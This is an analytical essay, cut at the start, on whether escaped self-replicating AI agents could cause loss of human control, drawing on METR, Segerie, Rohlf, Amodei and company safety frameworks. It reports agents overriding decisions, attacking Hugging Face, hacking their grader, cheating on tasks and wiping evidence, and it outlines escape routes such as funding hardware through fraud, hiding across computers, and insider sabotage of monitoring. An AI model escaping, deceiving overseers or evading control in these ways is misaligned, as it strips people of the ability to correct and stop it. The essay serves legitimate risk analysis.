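| Conficker, from 2008 | Not in six years | It reached millions, then shrank | No |
| OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | Yes, by stopping the tests | About 700 joined the attack | Briefly, by replacing a message board that OpenAI had closed |

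OpenAI's agents got around one decision, but the company could still end the tests whenever it chose.

Even a single agent that is easy to remove can override a decision. If it were in charge of a power grid, for example, it could ignore its operator until somebody disconnected it. How much agents can override depends on which systems people connect them to and what they can do there without approval. A company can therefore reduce this risk by withdrawing permissions, even if it can't find every unauthorized agent. However, agents that steal credentials may get some permissions back.

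Enormous damage does not require control either. In 2024, a faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and financial companies around the world, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). The update had no goals, and people could still decide how to repair their systems. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover. A lasting botnet could conceivably cause a catastrophe. For the loss of control to be permanent, the agents would also have to keep people from ever taking back what they had seized.

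### How persistence could lead to loss of control

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety argues that a population of AI agents that people can't eliminate would eventually take control. Segerie describes such a population as a neglected threat and probably a point of no return. If a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, rents for $1 an hour, an agent that steadily earns more than that can pay for itself and save up for copies, which can do the same. Segerie expects the population to level off at some point, but by then it might resemble an endemic virus.

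A self-sustaining population of AI agents would be very difficult to eliminate. People would already have shared the original model on file-sharing networks, so anyone could start it again. Some agents could lie dormant on local computers while cloud providers restarted their machines. Shutting down the internet long enough to stop the rest would eventually starve cities, because their food deliveries depend on it.

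The argument so far is about persistence, and the step from there to loss of control depends on natural selection. Segerie thinks selection for self-preservation would change the agents' goals as well as their abilities, and that they would come to compete with people for energy and space.

Segerie estimates a 60% probability of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control if agents can adapt fully, which includes hiding successfully and resisting shutdown. If agents had a 50% chance of ever reaching that stage, the overall probability would be 30%. Early agents might be "very dumb", and society might stop them if they caused enough disruption.

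The step from persistence to control is the weakest part of the argument, because selection favors the agents that leave the most successors, and those may not be the most powerful ones. If defenders find agents by noticing what they do, the quietest agents last longest. An agent that attacks power stations attracts far more attention than one that uses a little of a neglected computer's capacity. Removing many agents could therefore produce a population that is almost impossible to find and fairly harmless. It could also favor agents that attack the defenders, if attacking helped them survive better than hiding. No experiment has tested which outcome is more likely.

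Later evidence supports the first part of the argument more than the second. When Segerie wrote, GPT-4 had completed only a few of METR's replication tasks, and not reliably. Segerie guessed that full replication and adaptation might be six months or five years away. By May 2026, small models with published weights could break into test servers and install working copies of themselves. But those agents did not have to earn their dollar an hour, because researchers supplied the hardware.

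Grey and Segerie (2025) list autonomous replication as one of five dangerous capabilities, along with deception, situational awareness, power seeking and agency. They expect most real risks to combine several causes. This version of the case is more convincing, because an agent that could replicate but could not deceive anyone or pursue long-term plans would struggle to take control of much.

### From one escaped model to thousands of agents

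METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, describes the stages by which escaped AI agents could become a large population. First, a model's weights leave its developer's control because someone steals or publishes them or an AI system copies them out. The agents then make money, use it to get chips, and hide from the authorities by spreading themselves over many small groups of computers.

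In business email compromise, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect payments. METR estimated that AI agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of this market. The agents could rent chips through shell companies or buy gaming GPUs from ordinary shops. METR estimated that gaming GPUs made up about 10% of the computing power available for running AI models. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

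At $1 an hour, one GPU costs $8,760 a year, so $200 million would pay for about 23,000 GPUs for a year. If each agent needed eight GPUs, the population would level off at around 2,850. That would be a formidable criminal organization, but OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. Escaped agents would need far more income than that to outnumber the agents that people could use against them.

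METR later gave less priority to threats that depend on rogue replication, reasoning that rogue agents might not add much to the large-scale harm that malicious people could cause. A criminal with the same model can commit the same frauds, and can also open a bank account and sign a lease.

This is a good reason to expect less additional damage, but it doesn't settle whether people would lose control. Police can arrest a criminal or deter others from copying the crime. Neither works on an AI agent, as the security researcher Chris Rohlf points out: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers."

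METR has since studied whether agents could operate without permission inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces an agent's possible motive for starting such a "rogue deployment" to its training. Companies reward models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent might therefore take extra computing power just to finish its assignment, without any wish to escape or survive.

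### Why escaped agents might stay weak

Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, agrees that agents could probably pay for their own computers. They could write, program or run marketing schemes around the clock, and one reward for reporting a software flaw might cover several months of computing. They could also switch to cheaper, less accurate computation when money ran short. But Rohlf doubts that honest work would earn enough to train new models. The population could fine-tune itself for narrow tasks but would otherwise be limited to the abilities it started with.

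Agents could make much more money from crime. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to rent 570 GPUs for a year at $1 per GPU per hour. That is far too little to train a leading model, so the agents would need many such payments, and each one would bring in more police and security researchers.

Agents could also steal computing power by breaking into other people's machines, as worms do. Rohlf lists several reasons why large worm outbreaks became rarer after the 2000s:

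- Software flaws became too valuable for spying and crime to waste on a noisy worm.
- Owners installed patches sooner, and new protections made many flaws harder to exploit.
- Computers ran a wider variety of software.
- Defenders organized to detect worms and redirect their traffic.

An outsider also can't usually inspect a remote system closely enough to find a reliable way in. Rohlf expected AI to help defenders a lot and attackers only slightly, and judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term.

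That judgment rested partly on the fact that no model in 2024 could break into computers well enough. Palisade's tests and the Hugging Face attack showed that this is no longer true. But Rohlf had foreseen the first step when he warned that the more immediate risk was agents escaping from their test environments, because an agent can examine the software that confines it.

The economic part of the argument also applies to capable agents, because they still need expensive hardware and their payments and network traffic leave traces. Nobody has yet shown that a group of agents can cover its costs while defenders are trying to shut it down.

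### The warning about a lasting botnet

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the most specific recent warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay appeared in September 2026, so that means March to September 2027. Three months earlier, he had written only that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" biological ones.

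Amodei gives two reasons for the greater urgency. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have been catastrophic, and capabilities were improving quickly.

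Several critics blame the attack on poor security. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told ABC News that the test environments were "extremely lax" and that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blamed negligence. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) objected to the word "rogue" for a similar incident at Anthropic because the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

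These criticisms weaken the idea that the agents had their own agenda. They are a weaker response to Amodei, because an agent that uses forbidden means to reach an assigned goal can still do the damage. If lax security caused the incident, better security could prevent many others, but only at companies that improve it.

A bigger difference between the attack and the forecast is that OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test and ran on OpenAI's computers. The botnet in the forecast would have to keep running for months on other people's computers while the owners tried to remove it. More capable agents with the same goal might have no reason to stay once the test was over. Or they might take over computers to help with the test and leave programs running there afterward. The incident is much better evidence that agents will break rules than that they will persist.

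Taking over "the entire internet" would also be hard. A worm spreads only among computers that share a flaw. WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging recent worms, both used the same flaw in older versions of Windows. A swarm of AI agents could look for different flaws in different systems, so the variety of systems would protect the internet less against agents than against worms. But each new kind of target would take more work, and some experts told ABC News that a complete takeover was far-fetched.

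Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that cyberattacks already cost trillions of dollars a year worldwide and calls this "largely manageable". The estimated few hundred billion dollars in additional damage would be a serious loss but would not in itself mean that people had lost control. But Amodei expects the damage to grow if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

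In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation instead. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working within AI companies. It would also pace the development of frontier AI and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. These measures all apply to the companies that build the models, and none would remove an agent that had already escaped.

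### What has happened so far

Sourbut separates four kinds of rogue activity: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means entering someone else's system, and breaking out means leaving the environment meant to confine the agent. OpenAI's agents did both in the Hugging Face attack.

AISI found another case during its own tests. Fortune reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Wiping the evidence matters most for containment, because without records an operator can't easily tell what launched the agents.

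Sourbut considers full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical but perhaps close. After a full escape, the developer would have lost control of the agent and could no longer switch it off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told ABC News that an agent might escape by arranging to run on an outside cloud provider's hardware, either paying for it or using it without the paying customer's knowledge. He said it could then spread by hacking more machines or finding money. The cloud provider could still shut the agent down, so a population of such agents would sustain itself only if it found new hardware faster than providers and owners took it away.

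Insider infiltration threatens human decisions more directly, because an agent inside an organization may be able to influence what the organization does. For example, an agent at an AI company might tamper with the training of the next model or weaken the monitoring of other agents, all without copying itself.

### What the disagreement turns on

Escaped agents would need little just to persist, since a few copies on computers that nobody checks could last for years. To grow into a large population, they would need a lot of computing power. To override human decisions, they would also have to cope with defenders who have their own AI and keep getting better models.

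Escaped agents would have to compete for honest work with authorized copies of the same models, and competition tends to push pay down toward the cost of running them. Suppose an hour of work on a rented GPU pays $1.20 and the GPU costs $1. An authorized operator makes 20 cents. If providers keep closing an escaped agent's accounts and it loses a quarter of the time it has paid for, each useful hour costs it $1.33, so it loses 13 cents. Escaped agents would therefore probably need fraud or stolen hardware to get enough computing power to grow. Fraud attracts investigators, and owners of the most powerful hardware watch it closely. The neglected devices in people's homes are easier to steal time on, but they are slow.

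Rohlf expects AI to favor defense, and Amodei counts well-built AI systems among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. Even if attackers and defenders have equally good AI, some devices may be better protected than others because they get updates sooner. If both sides find the same flaw on the same day, a company that updates its computers overnight is exposed for hours, while a TV box that never receives updates is exposed until its owner throws it away. Defensive AI may therefore protect companies and power grids well but leave agents plenty of places to survive. People would then stay in control even though they could not eliminate the population.

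If escaped agents can't improve, the defenders' advantage grows over time. Suppose each agent leaves two successors on average, and each new generation of defensive AI cuts that number by 30%. The average falls to 1.4 and then to 0.98, so the population starts to shrink after two generations of defensive AI.

However, escaped agents can download a newer open-weight model as easily as anyone else, which would leave them only as far behind the frontier as the best open model. In 2024 Segerie thought open models were somewhat behind on computing power but not far behind on techniques, and called for a nonproliferation treaty. Such a treaty would put escaped agents further behind, but it would also deny open models to companies and researchers, including some defenders.

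Escaped agents could make some improvements without retraining. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, inherited notes nearly doubled the success rate. But training a better frontier model takes so much computing power that it would be hard to steal or hide. The rapid self-improvement that worries Amodei is taking place inside AI companies, which supply the chips. An agent that sought more power might therefore gain more by staying inside a company than by escaping. If so, a population on the internet is not the most likely route to losing control, even if it is the hardest to clean up.

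### Replication in company safety frameworks

AI companies at first treated the ability to replicate as a danger sign in itself. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for stricter safeguards once a model showed early signs of self-replication, which it defined as succeeding on half of a set of test tasks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked "model autonomy" as one of four categories of risk. The highest risk level in that category included any model that could profitably survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction.

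In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint for broader autonomous abilities. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically require stricter safeguards. A separate threshold covered the ability to do AI research.

Anthropic later also began to assess sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company's assessment concerns whether a model's own actions could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, so it can cover an agent that never leaves the company or copies itself.

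OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it stopped tracking model autonomy as a category and began tracking AI self-improvement. It made autonomous replication and adaptation a "research category", for risks that might become severe but did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Those criteria required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and to cause harm that was either immediate or impossible to undo.

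The shift toward self-improvement makes sense if the greatest danger comes from AI that speeds up its own development inside a company. But a population that nobody could eliminate would be impossible to undo, and the 2026 experiments made replication more plausible and showed how to measure parts of it. The case for leaving replication off the list now depends mainly on how severe the harm would be, and therefore on whether escaped agents could do much more than survive.
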